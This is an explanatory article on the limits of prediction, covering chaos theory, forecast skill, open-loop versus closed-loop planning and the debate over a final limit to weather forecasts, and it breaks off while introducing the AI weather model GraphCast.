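# Limits of Prediction and What They Mean for Planning

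## What a forecast and a plan require

Limits of prediction are bounds on how accurately and how far ahead an agent can foresee events. Some come from today's instruments and computers and will ease as these improve, while others would apply to any forecaster. Meteorologists, ecologists, mathematicians, economists and philosophers have studied them, mostly separately. The limits matter for planning because planning means choosing actions by their probable results. They also matter to a newer dispute about superintelligence, meaning an agent with far more cognitive ability than any human but still subject to physical law. The dispute is about how much such an agent could foresee and how much it could accomplish where it cannot foresee what will happen.

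### Laplace's intelligence

In 1814, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined a forecaster with no limits. His *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation, 1902) describes an intelligence that knows, at one instant, every force in nature and the position of everything in it, and that can do the calculation. For such a being, he wrote, "nothing would be uncertain". Later writers call it Laplace's demon.

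Laplace drew his confidence from astronomy. Edmond Halley had recognised that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 were the same one, and predicted that it would return at the end of 1758 or the start of 1759. Alexis Clairaut then calculated how Jupiter and Saturn would disturb its orbit, and predicted that it would pass closest to the sun near the beginning of April 1759. Laplace took the comet's return as confirmation and generalised from it. He held that a molecule of air follows a path as certain as a planet's orbit, and that the only difference between them comes from our ignorance.

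This is determinism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* loosely defines as the view that how things are at one time, plus natural law, fixes how they go afterward. Laplace had less support for it than his tone suggests. The historian Marij van Strien argues in *On the origins and foundations of Laplacian determinism* (2014) that Laplace relied on general philosophical principles, chiefly that nothing happens without a sufficient reason. He could not have proved from mechanics that a given starting state leads to only one future, because mathematicians had not yet developed the necessary theorem.

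Forecasters can leave open the question of whether determinism is true. Van Kampen (1991), in *Determinism and predictability*, pointed out that nobody can verify or falsify determinism, whereas predictability comes in degrees and varies with the phenomenon. Laplace's demon is useful for thinking about predictability because it shows what real forecasters lack. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, credit it with unlimited computation, the exact laws and the exact starting state. The demon also has a fourth advantage, which Laplace does not spell out. It observes from outside, so its predictions cannot change what happens.

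Inexact information, finite computing power and being part of the system each limit a forecaster in a different way. A forecaster who doesn't know the system's exact state starts with a small error, which in some systems grows exponentially. One with finite computing power may know the laws and the state perfectly and still get the answer too late, because some processes can't be calculated faster than they happen. A forecaster inside the system can also affect what happens in it. For example, a bank regulator who publishes a forecast of a bank run may start one.

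The loss of the exact laws is less familiar, and Frigg and colleagues built an example to show what it does. They imagine fish in a pond, with the population *r* measured as a fraction of the most the pond can hold, and one generation a week. The forecaster believes in this law:

$$r_{t+1} = 4r_t(1-r_t)$$

The true law adds a correction so slight that the two laws never disagree by more than 0.005 over a single week. When 1,024 starting values consistent with the true one were run forward under both laws, the resulting probability distributions overlapped fairly well after two weeks and after four. After eight weeks they barely overlapped, and the forecaster with the nearly correct law was giving high probability to things that did not happen. A second forecaster, who had the true law but the same imprecise knowledge of the starting state, still gave sound probabilities at week eight.

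Frigg and colleagues conclude that a slightly wrong law is a bigger problem than a slightly wrong starting state, because probabilities can represent uncertainty about the state but can't correct for a faulty model as well. The pond example alone is not enough to support that conclusion. It uses one starting point in a toy equation, which proves that a nearly right law can give badly misleading results but doesn't show how often working models do so.

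### Forecasts, baselines and skill

A forecast is a statement about the future state of something. It can be a single value ("12 millimetres of rain") or a set of probabilities. Its lead time is the time between the statement and the event. The percentage of forecasts that prove correct can be a misleading measure of skill. In 1884 Sergeant John Finley claimed that 96.6% of his forecasts of "tornado" or "no tornado" for regions of the United States had been correct. A critic named Gilbert replied that, because tornadoes are rare, a forecaster who never predicted one would have been right about 98% of the time.

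Gilbert's imaginary rival is a baseline: a simple forecast that takes no insight to produce. Common baselines are a random guess, persistence (tomorrow will be like today) and climatology, the long-run record for the place and season. Skill is the improvement of a forecast over a stated baseline, by a stated score. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group under the World Meteorological Organization, expresses it as a fraction of the improvement that was there to be had:

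$$\text{skill} = \frac{\text{score of forecast} - \text{score of baseline}}{\text{perfect score} - \text{score of baseline}}$$

A value of 1 means a perfect forecast, 0 means no better than the baseline, and a negative value means worse.

The working group illustrates its scores with an invented year of daily rain forecasts, in which 304 of 365 were right, or 83%. Someone who said "dry" every morning would have been right on the year's 260 dry days, and against that baseline the forecaster's skill is 44/105, about 0.42. Against random guesses that call for rain equally often, the same forecasts have a skill of 0.61. A skill figure is hard to interpret without its baseline, and Finley's record shows how much the choice of baseline can change the result. He did worse than a forecaster who never predicted a tornado, yet CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page from an Australian weather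 research centre, puts him 36% ahead of random chance.

Forecast skill usually shrinks as lead time grows. The forecast horizon is the lead time beyond which a forecast is no better than a simple baseline such as the long-run average. In *The Forecast Skill Horizon*, Buizza and Leutbecher (2015) measured it for forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. They compared ensemble forecasts, which derive probabilities from a set of model runs with slightly different starting conditions, against the spread of weather in the historical record. Ecologists sometimes define the horizon as the point where a forecast stops being good enough for its user, as Petchey, Pontarp and colleagues (2015) do in *The ecological forecast horizon, and examples of its uses and determinants*. For a demanding user, that point comes well before skill reaches zero.

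Beyond the prediction horizon, a forecaster still has the baseline, which may be very informative. Nobody needs a weather model to know that Moscow will be cold in January ten years from now. But knowing the present state of the atmosphere no longer improves the forecast.

### One path or an average

Whether it rains tomorrow afternoon depends on the particular path the atmosphere takes, but a great many different paths lead to nearly the same average rainfall for July. If a storm forecast for the 12th arrives on the 14th, the forecast is wrong but the monthly average does not change. Predicting the monthly average instead of one afternoon's rain is an example of coarse-graining, which means describing a system with fewer, larger-scale variables and leaving out the fine detail.

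Coarse-graining often lengthens the forecast horizon, and Buizza and Leutbecher measured the effect. One of their variables was the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, a standard index of large-scale weather. In the northern hemisphere, the horizon was 21 days for its value at a given moment and 26 days for eight-day averages. When they also smoothed away all but the broadest spatial patterns, the horizon was beyond 28 days, the longest lead time they could check. Across all their variables, each extra day of averaging lengthened the horizon by roughly half a day.

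An eight-day average centred on day 20 includes day 16, which is easier to forecast. This does not fully explain the gain, because when tested, forecasts of the averages still beat the averaged scores of the day-by-day forecasts. But the gain can be small. For tropical temperature high in the atmosphere, the same averaging and smoothing extended the horizon only from 19.5 days to 20.5.

A reservoir operator can use a forecast of July's total rainfall directly, but a couple planning an outdoor wedding cannot, however accurate it is, because they need to know whether it will rain on the day.

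### What more knowledge would remove

Laplace treated probability as a measure of what a person does not know, and he illustrated this with three urns, A, B and C. One holds only black balls and the other two hold only white. For someone who knows only this, the probability that a ball drawn from C is black is one third. It rises to one half if they learn that A holds white balls, and to one if they learn that B does too, although the contents of C have not changed.

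Uncertainty of this sort is reducible because more knowledge would remove it. Irreducible uncertainty is what remains after an agent has learned everything it can. On Laplace's view, the demon has no irreducible uncertainty. But if the laws of nature involve chance, even the demon has some, and the best it can do, as Frigg and colleagues note, is give exactly the right probabilities.

For an agent less capable than Laplace's demon, whether an uncertainty is reducible depends on what that agent can observe. Suppose that someone permanently seals urns A and B. A person standing in front of them can't improve on a probability of one third, even though the answer is a fact and whoever filled the urns knows it. Likewise, a ship's captain without satellite images may have no way to reduce an uncertainty about tomorrow's wind that a forecaster ashore can reduce in a minute. A claim that an uncertainty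 is irreducible is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what the agent can observe.

A poor forecasting record does not show whether the model or an intrinsic limit is to blame. Petchey and colleagues distinguish the predictability that a particular model achieves from the predictability that the best possible model would achieve. A wide gap suggests a bad model, while a narrow one suggests an intrinsic limit, a forecast horizon that no improvement in data or models can extend. Forecasters observe only their own model's performance, however, so they have to estimate how well the best possible model would perform.

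The time of observation also matters. A driver may be unable to find out at breakfast whether a bridge will be jammed at nine, but she can see whether it is when she's on the approach road at nine.

### Open-loop plans and closed-loop policies

Planning means choosing actions by their expected consequences. In the standard formulation the agent lists the actions open to it, estimates for each action *a* the probability of every outcome *o*, and picks the action with the highest value of

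$$\sum_o P(o \mid a)\,U(o)$$

where *U(o)* is how good the outcome would be. The forecasts in this formula are conditional, of the form "if I do this, then that". And they only need to be good enough to rank the actions. A commuter who knows that the train always beats the bus can choose correctly without any idea of when either will arrive.

This is one reason why a forecast's quality can differ from its value to a decision maker. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research gives the example of a model that predicts isolated thunderstorms in the right region but the wrong spots. The model scores badly but may greatly help someone writing the public forecast. The group also describes a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which scores very well but helps almost nobody.

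It also matters whether the agent can make new observations as it acts. An open-loop plan is a sequence of actions that the agent fixes in advance and carries out without observing again. A closed-loop policy is a rule for choosing each action based on what the agent has observed so far.

The driver from earlier has to cross a city with a river through it. The bridge route takes 30 minutes when the bridge is clear and 60 when it is jammed, while the tunnel route always takes 40. The bridge jams on half of all mornings, and nobody can tell at breakfast which mornings those will be. If she must choose at home, she takes the tunnel, because the bridge route averages 45 minutes. If both routes share a first stretch, up to a junction from which she can see the bridge, she can choose there instead. She then takes the bridge if it is clear and the tunnel if it is not, and averages 35 minutes, even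 though her forecast at breakfast is no better than before.

An open-loop plan is a closed-loop policy that ignores its observations, so the best closed-loop policy can never do worse on average than the best fixed plan, provided that observing uses no time or other resources. Over many steps the difference can become very large. Laplace calculated that a story passed along by twenty witnesses, each reliable nine times in ten, has less than one chance in eight of still being true at the end. The same arithmetic applies to a memorised route of twenty streets, each independently open with probability 9/10. The driver has more than seven chances in eight of meeting a closed street, which delays her by a few minutes if she can go round it but makes the plan fail if she can't.

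A limit on prediction does not necessarily limit what a plan can achieve. At breakfast the driver cannot forecast the jam at all, but she still averages 35 minutes, the same as a driver with perfect foresight would. If she could not see the bridge from the junction, her average would go back up to 40 minutes, even though the traffic would be just as unpredictable as before.

Anyone who reasons from "no agent could foresee this" to "no agent could bring that about" must therefore also show that success depends on the detail nobody can foresee, and that observing and correcting along the way would come too late or take too many resources. This is sometimes easy to show. A lottery player must choose the numbers before the draw and cannot change them afterwards, and in a fair draw a cleverer player has no better chance of matching them than anyone else.

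## How chaos makes small errors grow

A forecaster who knows the exact laws of a system still has to measure its present state, and every measurement contains some error. Often the error stays small. For example, a clock that is one minute fast today will still be about one minute fast next week. In chaotic systems, the error grows until the forecast is useless, even though the laws contain no randomness. Chaos is deterministic motion in which nearby starting states separate exponentially while staying in a bounded region.

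### Lorenz's discovery

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz came across the effect by accident in the early 1960s. According to Physics Today's *Chaos at fifty*, most forecasters then predicted tomorrow's weather as a weighted sum of features of today's. Lorenz wanted to test that method against a simplified weather model with 12 variables, which he ran on a Royal McBee LGP-30 computer. He repeated part of a run by typing in numbers from an earlier printout, which showed only three decimal places, fewer than the computer had used. The new run matched the old one at first, then drifted away until the two showed completely different weather.

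He went on to find the same behaviour in a much simpler model. Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, used three equations for the circulation of a fluid heated from below:

$$\dot{x} = 10(y-x), \qquad \dot{y} = x(28-z)-y, \qquad \dot{z} = xy-\tfrac{8}{3}z$$

Here *x* is the speed of the circulation, *y* and *z* describe temperature differences in the fluid, and a dot means the rate of change. The solutions stay within bounds but never repeat. Lorenz found that such solutions are usually unstable, so slightly different starting states can develop into very different ones. Since weather observations are always inexact and incomplete, he doubted that precise, very long-range forecasts were possible.

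### The horizon formula

Suppose that two copies of a chaotic system start a small distance δ apart. After a time *t* the distance between them is roughly

$$d(t) \approx \delta\, e^{\lambda t}$$

The number λ is the Lyapunov exponent, the average exponential rate at which small errors grow. Its inverse, 1/λ, is the Lyapunov time, in which an error grows by a factor of about 2.7. Magri, Novoa and Özalp (2026) explain how to measure λ in *Prediction of chaotic dynamics from data*. A researcher runs a simulation until it settles into its usual range, makes a copy with a tiny disturbance, runs both, and plots the logarithm of the distance between them against time. The slope of the straight part is λ. For Lorenz's three equations, λ is about 0.905, so the Lyapunov time is about 1.1 units of model time.

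If the forecaster can tolerate an error of Δ, the forecast is good until δ has grown to Δ. Setting δe^(λT) equal to Δ and taking logarithms gives

$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta}$$

When Δ is about as large as the typical difference between two randomly chosen states, *T* is roughly the forecast horizon. A user who needs more accurate forecasts would choose a smaller Δ, which gives a shorter *T*.

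Because the initial error δ is inside the logarithm, reducing it extends the forecast horizon only modestly. Making δ ten times smaller adds ln 10 ÷ λ, or 2.3 Lyapunov times, however precise the measurement already was. The horizon is 6.9 Lyapunov times when the initial error is a thousandth of the tolerated error, 13.8 when it is a millionth, and 20.7 when it is a billionth. If errors grew in proportion to time, each tenfold gain in precision would make the horizon ten times longer.

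In *Predictability*, Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues derive this formula but warn that it is too simple for realistic systems. The exponent is a long-run average. Over short periods, errors can grow faster or more slowly, so some starting states allow longer forecasts than others. The formula also applies only to very small errors. Larger ones may grow at a different rate, as they do in the atmosphere, where errors in small features grow faster than errors in large ones.

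A positive exponent doesn't guarantee chaos. ChaosBook, an online graduate textbook, gives the example of a ball bouncing off one or two round disks. Nearby paths separate, but then the ball leaves and the paths never come close again. With three disks, the ball can take many more routes, and paths that have separated can approach each other and separate again. This repeated stretching and folding lets errors keep growing in a limited space.

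### One binary digit per step

The doubling map shows how predictability is lost. It takes a number between 0 and 1, doubles it, and drops any whole part.

$$x_{t+1} = 2x_t \bmod 1$$

Starting from 0.3, the rule gives 0.6, then 0.2, then 0.4. In binary, where the digits after the point stand for halves, quarters, eighths and so on, doubling moves every digit one place to the left. Dropping the whole part then deletes the digit that crossed the point:

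$$0.1011001\ldots \;\to\; 0.011001\ldots \;\to\; 0.11001\ldots \;\to\; 0.1001\ldots$$

A forecaster who has measured the first seven binary digits of the state knows six digits of the next state and five of the one after. After seven steps the forecaster knows none, and the state could be anywhere between 0 and 1. The error doubles at each step, so λ is ln 2, and the horizon formula also gives seven steps. A forecast of 100 steps would need a measurement accurate to one part in 10³⁰.

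The rule involves no chance, and the starting number determines everything that follows. But Boffetta and colleagues note that for almost every starting number, nobody could tell its binary digits from a series of fair coin tosses. A forecaster who has run out of measured digits therefore can't predict the next one any better than a coin toss.

Kolmogorov-Sinai entropy measures this loss for chaotic systems in general. To define it, mathematicians divide the possible states into small cells and record which cell the system occupies at regular intervals. Paths that start in the same cell spread over more and more cells, so the number of different records a forecaster would typically see grows with time *t* as e^(ht). The entropy is the value that *h* approaches as the cells shrink. Dividing it by ln 2 converts it to bits per unit of time, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.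 In the doubling map, the number of possible records doubles at every step, so the loss is one bit per step.

A system with several variables has several Lyapunov exponents, one for each independent direction of error. The entropy is at most the sum of the positive exponents, and typically equals it. Lorenz's equations have exponents of about 0.905, 0 and −14.57, which implies a loss of roughly 1.3 bits of information per unit of time.

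Boffetta and colleagues illustrate this with a message to Mars. The sender wants a friend there to reproduce a chaotic sequence to within a fixed tolerance, and transmits the law and a starting state. The friend can calculate the sequence until the error reaches the tolerance, and then needs a correction from Earth. For a system with one variable, these corrections take λ/ln 2 bits per unit of time on average. Keeping track of a chaotic system requires new measurements at about this rate, because calculation cannot supply the missing digits.

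### Twelve bounces of a pinball

*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) applies this reasoning to the three round disks near the top of a pinball table. In this simplified game, the ball moves without friction and rebounds perfectly. Each disk has a radius *R* of 2 cm, and the gap *L* between neighbouring disks is at least 5 cm. The player tries to keep the ball bouncing between the disks for as long as possible.

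Imagine two parallel paths towards the same disk, a tiny distance *db* apart. If a path is off-centre by a distance *b*, the ball hits the disk at an angle θ from the head-on point, where *b* = *R* sin θ. The two paths therefore hit at angles that differ by *dθ* = *db*/(*R* cos θ). A ball bounces off at the same angle at which it arrived, so the directions afterwards differ by twice as much. By the time the ball has crossed the gap to the next disk, the distance between the paths is

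$$db_1 \;\ge\; 2L\,d\theta \;=\; \frac{2L}{R\cos\theta}\,db_0 \;\ge\; \frac{2L}{R}\,db_0$$

The last step holds because cos θ is never more than 1. With Heninger's measurements, 2*L*/*R* is 5, so the error grows at least fivefold with each bounce.

An initial error of 10⁻¹⁰ m, about the diameter of an atom, grows to 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so if one path hits a disk in the centre, the other misses it. Making the launch ten times more precise adds only about 1.4 predictable bounces. A launcher accurate to a thousandth of a millimetre would let us predict about six bounces, and making it ten thousand times more accurate, down to the size of an atom, would only double that number.

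Heninger treats the size of an atom as a limit that no technology could get past, citing Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, under which the more precisely an object's position is fixed, the less precise its velocity must be. This puts the quantum limit too early, because the principle constrains heavy objects less than light ones, and a steel pinball weighs about 80 grams. If the ball moved at one metre per second and the errors in position and velocity were evenly balanced, the total error would be around 10⁻¹⁷ m when it reached the next disk. That is ten million times smaller than an atom, and at fivefold growth per bounce it takes about 22 bounces to reach 2.4 cm. In a real machine, manufacturing errors and the jitter of warm atoms would ruin the forecast much sooner. Heninger's main point still holds, since prediction would fail after about 22 bounces even at the quantum limit, but the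 figure of 12 comes from assuming atomic precision, not from quantum mechanics.

A quantum calculation does not recover the ball's path either. Quantum mechanics represents the ball as a wave packet, a wave concentrated in a small region. While the packet is narrow, its centre follows the classical path. But each reflection from a curved disk widens it at the same rate as neighbouring classical paths separate. Once it is as wide as a disk, part of it hits the next disk and part passes by, and after another bounce or two it covers the whole table. The square of the wave's magnitude gives the probability of finding the ball at each place, but the calculation does not determine where a player who looks will see it.

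### Planets and black holes

Laplace took his confidence in prediction from astronomy, but the French astronomer Jacques Laskar used computer calculations in 1989 to show that the Solar System is chaotic too. Boekholt, Portegies Zwart and Valtonen (2020), in *Gargantuan chaotic gravitational three-body systems and their irreversibility to the Planck length*, cite his work for a Lyapunov time of about 5 million years. The astronomical forecasts Laplace knew covered decades, far too short a time for errors to grow noticeably.

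| System | Growth of small errors | Gain from ten times more precision |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling map | 2-fold per step | 3.3 steps |
| Lorenz's three equations | 2.7-fold per 1.1 time units | 2.5 time units |
| Three-disk pinball | at least 5-fold per bounce | at most 1.4 bounces |
| Solar System | 2.7-fold per 5 million years | about 12 million years |

*Mercury, Mars, Venus and the Earth* (2009), a summary from Laskar's institute in Paris, the IMCCE, puts the limit for precise prediction of the planets' motion at a few tens of millions of years. To look further ahead, Laskar and Gastineau simulated the next 5 billion years 2,501 times for *Existence of collisional trajectories of Mercury, Mars and Venus with the Earth* (2009), using different starting states that all fit what astronomers know. In most runs, the planets' orbits stayed much as they are now. In about 1%, Mercury's orbit became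 so elongated that the planet could hit Venus or the Sun.

Science News' *Solar system's future could be bumpy* describes one run in which Mars passes within 800 kilometres of the Earth about 3.34 billion years from now. Laskar and Gastineau started 201 further runs from that encounter. Mars left the Solar System in 5 of them, and the other 196 ended in collisions, 48 of which involved the Earth. Nobody can know which of these futures will happen, but the runs still support a probability forecast. The 1% figure is rough because it comes from about 25 runs.

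Some three-body systems are much harder to predict. Boekholt and colleagues simulated 1,212 of them, each with three equal masses that start at rest and fall towards one another. After several close encounters, one body usually escapes and leaves the other two orbiting each other. The researchers checked each simulation by running it forwards to the escape and then backwards to see whether it returned to its starting point. At close to ordinary computer precision, about half of the systems did not return. According to their fitted curve, halving the share of failures requires a calculation more than ten billion times as precise.

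They then applied the curve to three black holes, each with a million times the Sun's mass, about three light years apart. Up to 5% of such systems would require a precision finer than the Planck length, about 10⁻³⁵ m, the scale at which physicists expect current theories of space and gravity to fail. Boekholt and colleagues call these systems fundamentally unpredictable. They calculated the 5% figure using Newton's laws, and it applies only to systems with no overall rotation.

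### What stays predictable

Some properties of a chaotic system remain predictable. Heninger's idealised ball never changes speed, so a forecaster knows its energy after a million bounces as well as after one. The total energy and angular momentum of an isolated group of planets also stay constant, however the planets move. In Lorenz's equations, the large negative exponent means that errors in one direction shrink extremely fast. A state disturbed in that direction soon returns to the system's usual range, so a forecaster can rule out most conceivable states even far past the horizon.

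Long-run statistics are often predictable as well. Magri and colleagues give the example of engineers running a fluid simulation twice from the same start, on different numbers of processors. Tiny rounding differences soon make the two flows look nothing alike, but their statistics remain equivalent. Boekholt and colleagues computed how long their three-body systems lasted before breaking up, once with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ and once with 10⁻⁷⁰. The same starting state could give very different lifetimes, but a statistical test found no difference between the two distributions. Errors in the model's equations, unlike these small errors in the state, can still make the statistics wrong.

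Chaotic systems can also have regions of regular motion. *Isles of regularity in a sea of chaos* (2024) maps three-body encounters at increasing magnification and finds regular regions at every scale, including below the Planck length. A microscopic disturbance within one of these regions does not change the outcome. Skilled pinball players do something similar when they catch the ball on a flipper and aim for a ramp that brings it back.

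### Machine-learned forecasts

A forecaster who learns the law from data has an imperfect law as well as an imperfect starting state. *Flow map learning in nonlinear vector autoregressive models* (2026) combines the two errors. If errors grow by a factor *L* per step and the model adds a new error ε each time, the total after *n* steps is at most about

$$e_n \approx L^n e_0 + \varepsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{n-1})$$

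The formula fits the fish-pond example of Frigg and colleagues well. Errors there double each week on average, and the forecaster's law was wrong by up to 0.005. The formula gives an error of up to 0.075 after four weeks, when the forecasts were still fairly good. After eight weeks it gives up to 1.3, which is more than the whole range of possible populations, and the forecasts had failed by then.

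Researchers usually test machine-learned forecasts on Lorenz's 1963 equations and count how many Lyapunov times pass before the forecast departs from the true path by a set amount. The best earlier methods reached about 13. Schötz and Boers (2025), in *Machine-Precision Prediction of Low-Dimensional Chaotic Systems from Noise-Free Data*, reached 36. Their method fits high-degree polynomials that map each recorded state to the next, and it calculates with more than 150 significant digits.

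This was an improvement in the model. When Schötz and Boers ran the true equations from the same starting states, the forecasts lasted 34.7 Lyapunov times, so the learned law predicted as well as the true equations. The remaining error came from rounding the starting state, which they had stored in ordinary 64-bit precision. The horizon formula gives about 35 Lyapunov times for an error of that size. When they kept all the extra digits in the data too, the forecasts lasted 105 Lyapunov times.

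Schötz and Boers conclude that chaotic systems are in principle predictable over any length of time, given enough sufficiently precise measurements. The horizon formula is consistent with this, but it implies that a forecast of 105 Lyapunov times needs a starting state accurate to about one part in 10⁴⁶. In an apparatus one metre across, the allowed error would be far smaller than the Planck length.

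Other recent gains also come from better models. With enough training data, the method in *Model discovery for dynamical systems with complex-valued product units* (2026) often recovers the true equations exactly. Its forecasts then stay accurate indefinitely, but only because the test supplies the true starting state. In *Panda*, Lai, Bao and Gilpin (2025) trained one model on about 20,000 artificial chaotic systems. It beat several general-purpose forecasting models on about 9,300 systems outside its training data, so a forecaster may need less data about each new system. In *Certified World Models* (2026), a learned model of Lorenz's equations still follows the horizon formula, and the length of its forecasts grows with the logarithm of the initial precision at the rate calculated from the Lyapunov exponent.

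A program can forecast some chaotic systems well without a better model or a more accurate starting state. *Context parroting* (2025) tests a method that only copies earlier stretches of the record, and finds that it beats pretrained forecasting models on chaotic systems they were not trained on. Outperforming such models is therefore weak evidence that a program has learned a system's laws.

Most of these tests use data without measurement noise. *Position* (2026), a paper on time-series modelling, points out that every reported forecast of many Lyapunov times comes from such data, and regards a horizon approaching one Lyapunov time as a good result. Even with a perfect model, if instruments measure the state to within 1% of its usual spread and the forecaster tolerates an error of half that spread, the formula gives only 3.9 Lyapunov times. With noisy data, the forecasts of Schötz and Boers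 lasted as long as those made with the true equations from the same noisy start. Forecasting further would require knowing the present state better, through better instruments or by fitting the model to a series of past measurements. Reducing the initial error a hundredfold would add 4.6 Lyapunov times.

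## Whether weather forecasts have a final limit

In a simple chaotic system such as Lorenz's three equations, a forecaster can predict as far ahead as she likes if she measures the starting state precisely enough. This may not be true of the atmosphere. Lorenz argued in 1969 that there is a finite limit to how far ahead weather can be predicted, however small the initial error, and meteorologists have long put that limit at about two weeks. AI weather models have reopened the debate about this limit, partly because they forecast well even though they apparently lack the process behind Lorenz's argument.

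### How errors spread from small eddies to large ones

A low-pressure system a thousand kilometres wide contains many clouds, and each cloud contains many smaller eddies. According to Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, Lorenz estimated that errors in the position and strength of a low-pressure system double about every three days. Errors in single clouds double faster, and errors in the turbulence beneath them double faster still. These motions interact, so an error in the eddies soon alters the cloud, which later shifts the whole system.

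Lorenz (1969) proposed in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* that there is a limit to how far ahead some fluids can be predicted. In these fluids, two states that differ by a tiny observational error become as different as two randomly chosen states within a finite time, and reducing the error does not lengthen that time. Palmer calls this the real butterfly effect, to distinguish it from the milder sensitivity of Lorenz's 1963 equations.

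The argument depends on how long an error takes to spread from eddies of one size to eddies twice as wide. Lorenz took this to be roughly the time in which an eddy turns over, which is its width divided by its speed. The speed follows from the energy spectrum, which describes how much kinetic energy the flow has at each wavenumber *k*. (The wavenumber doubles when the width of the eddy halves.) For a spectrum proportional to *k*⁻ⁿ, *Chaotic measures as an alternative to spectral measures for analysing turbulent flow* (2024) gives Lorenz's result as

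$$\tau(k) \propto k^{(n-3)/2}$$

In three-dimensional turbulence *n* is 5/3, which makes τ proportional to *k*^(−2/3). An eddy half as wide as another moves 0.79 times as fast, so it turns over in 0.63 of the time. Let *T* be the time an error takes to reach the largest eddies from eddies half their width. An error that starts in infinitely small eddies then reaches the largest ones after

$$T\,(1 + 0.63 + 0.63^2 + 0.63^3 + \dots) = \frac{T}{1-0.63} \approx 2.7\,T$$

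Suppose the largest eddies are 5,000 km wide and *T* is five days, a round number chosen only for illustration. The whole process then takes 13.5 days. A forecaster who knew everything about eddies wider than 20 km, and nothing about smaller ones, could forecast 13.2 days ahead. Perfect knowledge of all the smaller eddies would add about eight hours.

### Why the energy spectrum matters

If *n* is 3 instead of 5/3, the exponent in Lorenz's formula is zero. An eddy half as wide then moves half as fast, so it takes just as long to turn over. Each halving of the smallest known eddy's size adds another full *T* to the forecast horizon, which has no upper limit. The horizon grows with the logarithm of the precision, as in ordinary chaos.

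*A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* explains that Lorenz emphasised results for a −5/3 energy spectrum at the scale of weather systems, where both theory and observation favour −3. This was a serious objection to his model. *Long range predictability of atmospheric flows* (2001) finds that in two-dimensional flow, interaction among many scales can even make the largest motions more predictable.

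The real atmosphere has both slopes. *A New Theoretical Framework for Understanding Multiscale Atmospheric Predictability* (Sun and Zhang, 2020) gives a slope of −3 for large weather systems, while smaller motions behave more like turbulence, with a slope of −5/3. The slope changes at a width of around 400 km. In Lorenz's sum for this mixed spectrum, an error must double in width four times to spread from 400 km to 6,400 km, and each doubling takes *T*. The infinitely many doublings below 400 km together add only 1.7*T*. The total is 5.7*T*, about twice as long as before but still finite. The slope at large scales therefore affects how far away the limit is, but not whether it exists, which depends on the slope at small scales.

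This is a scaling argument, not a proof. Palmer notes that nobody knows whether the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid flow, have this property, and that the question is related to an unsolved problem for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a prize. Viscosity also stops the sum before it reaches infinitely small eddies. Pielke, Shen and Zeng (2024), in *Butterfly effects*, conclude that a real butterfly cannot cause a tornado, because molecular friction dominates at that scale. Palmer, Döring and Seregin (2014), in *The real butterfly effect*, make a more limited claim to which this objection does not apply. They think the effect exists for disturbances that are small compared with weather systems but much larger than the scale at which viscosity dominates. They also describe it as intermittent, so some weather situations are more predictable than others.

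### Where the two-week figure comes from

Meteorologists usually score large-scale forecasts by the anomaly correlation. This is the correlation between the forecast's departures from the long-run average and the actual departures, usually for the height of the 500-hectopascal surface. By convention, a forecast is useful while this correlation stays above 0.6, which is a stricter standard than the forecast horizon.

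*What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) puts the practical limit of the best physics-based model at about ten days, up from seven days thirty years earlier. Better instruments, models and computers can extend this practical limit, but not the intrinsic limit.

*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) traces the two-week figure, often credited to Lorenz, to a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues. Errors in an early global model had doubled every five days, and extrapolation gave a limit of about two weeks. At that rate, an error grows sevenfold in two weeks. But steady doubling alone does not produce an intrinsic limit, because each halving of the initial error would extend the forecast by another five days. An intrinsic limit requires Lorenz's mechanism or something like it.

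Zhang and colleagues looked for that limit with much better models. They used the 9-km global model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts and started from six dates, three in December 2015 and three in June 2016. For each date they ran ten 20-day forecasts whose starting states differed by as much as the uncertainty left by present observations, then ten more with differences a tenth as large. They compared the runs with one another, not with the real weather, so faults in the model did not count as errors.

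With realistic uncertainty, the runs became as different as randomly chosen weather after 10 to 12 days. With a tenth of the uncertainty, this took 14 to 15 days. Two of the closely matched forecasts, the control run and one other, had almost the same weather on 24 December but disagreed completely about early January 2016. By day 15, the other run had slightly warm conditions over northern Europe and extreme cold over most of the United States. Neither forecast matched the actual weather, which included a severe cold spell in northern Europe.

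The spread among the runs closely followed the equation

$$\frac{d\varepsilon}{dt} = (\alpha\varepsilon + \beta)(1-\varepsilon)$$

where ε is the error as a fraction of its final level. The term αε is ordinary exponential growth, and β represents error that keeps arriving from small scales however good the starting state was. While ε is small, the factor (1 − ε) is close to 1. An initial error ε₀ then reaches a level Δ after

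$$T = \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\ln\frac{\Delta + \beta/\alpha}{\varepsilon_0 + \beta/\alpha}$$

This is the horizon formula for simple chaos with β/α added to both errors. Unless β is zero, the gains from extra precision shrink once ε₀ falls below β/α, and even perfect initial conditions give a finite horizon. Zhang and colleagues calculated that reducing the initial error more than tenfold might add only hours or minutes. That estimate relies on the fitted equation, since their simulations did not go beyond a tenfold reduction.

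Forecasts of small features reach their limit much sooner. In the same experiments, forecasts lost all skill in less than three days for features narrower than 200 km and in less than ten days for those narrower than 1,000 km. Errors grew similarly in a single pair of ten-day runs with a 3-km American model.

### Starting states found with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim challenge the two-week limit with GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind. Such models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. GraphCast takes two states of the atmosphere six hours apart and predicts the state six hours after the second. To forecast further ahead, it uses its own outputs as inputs.

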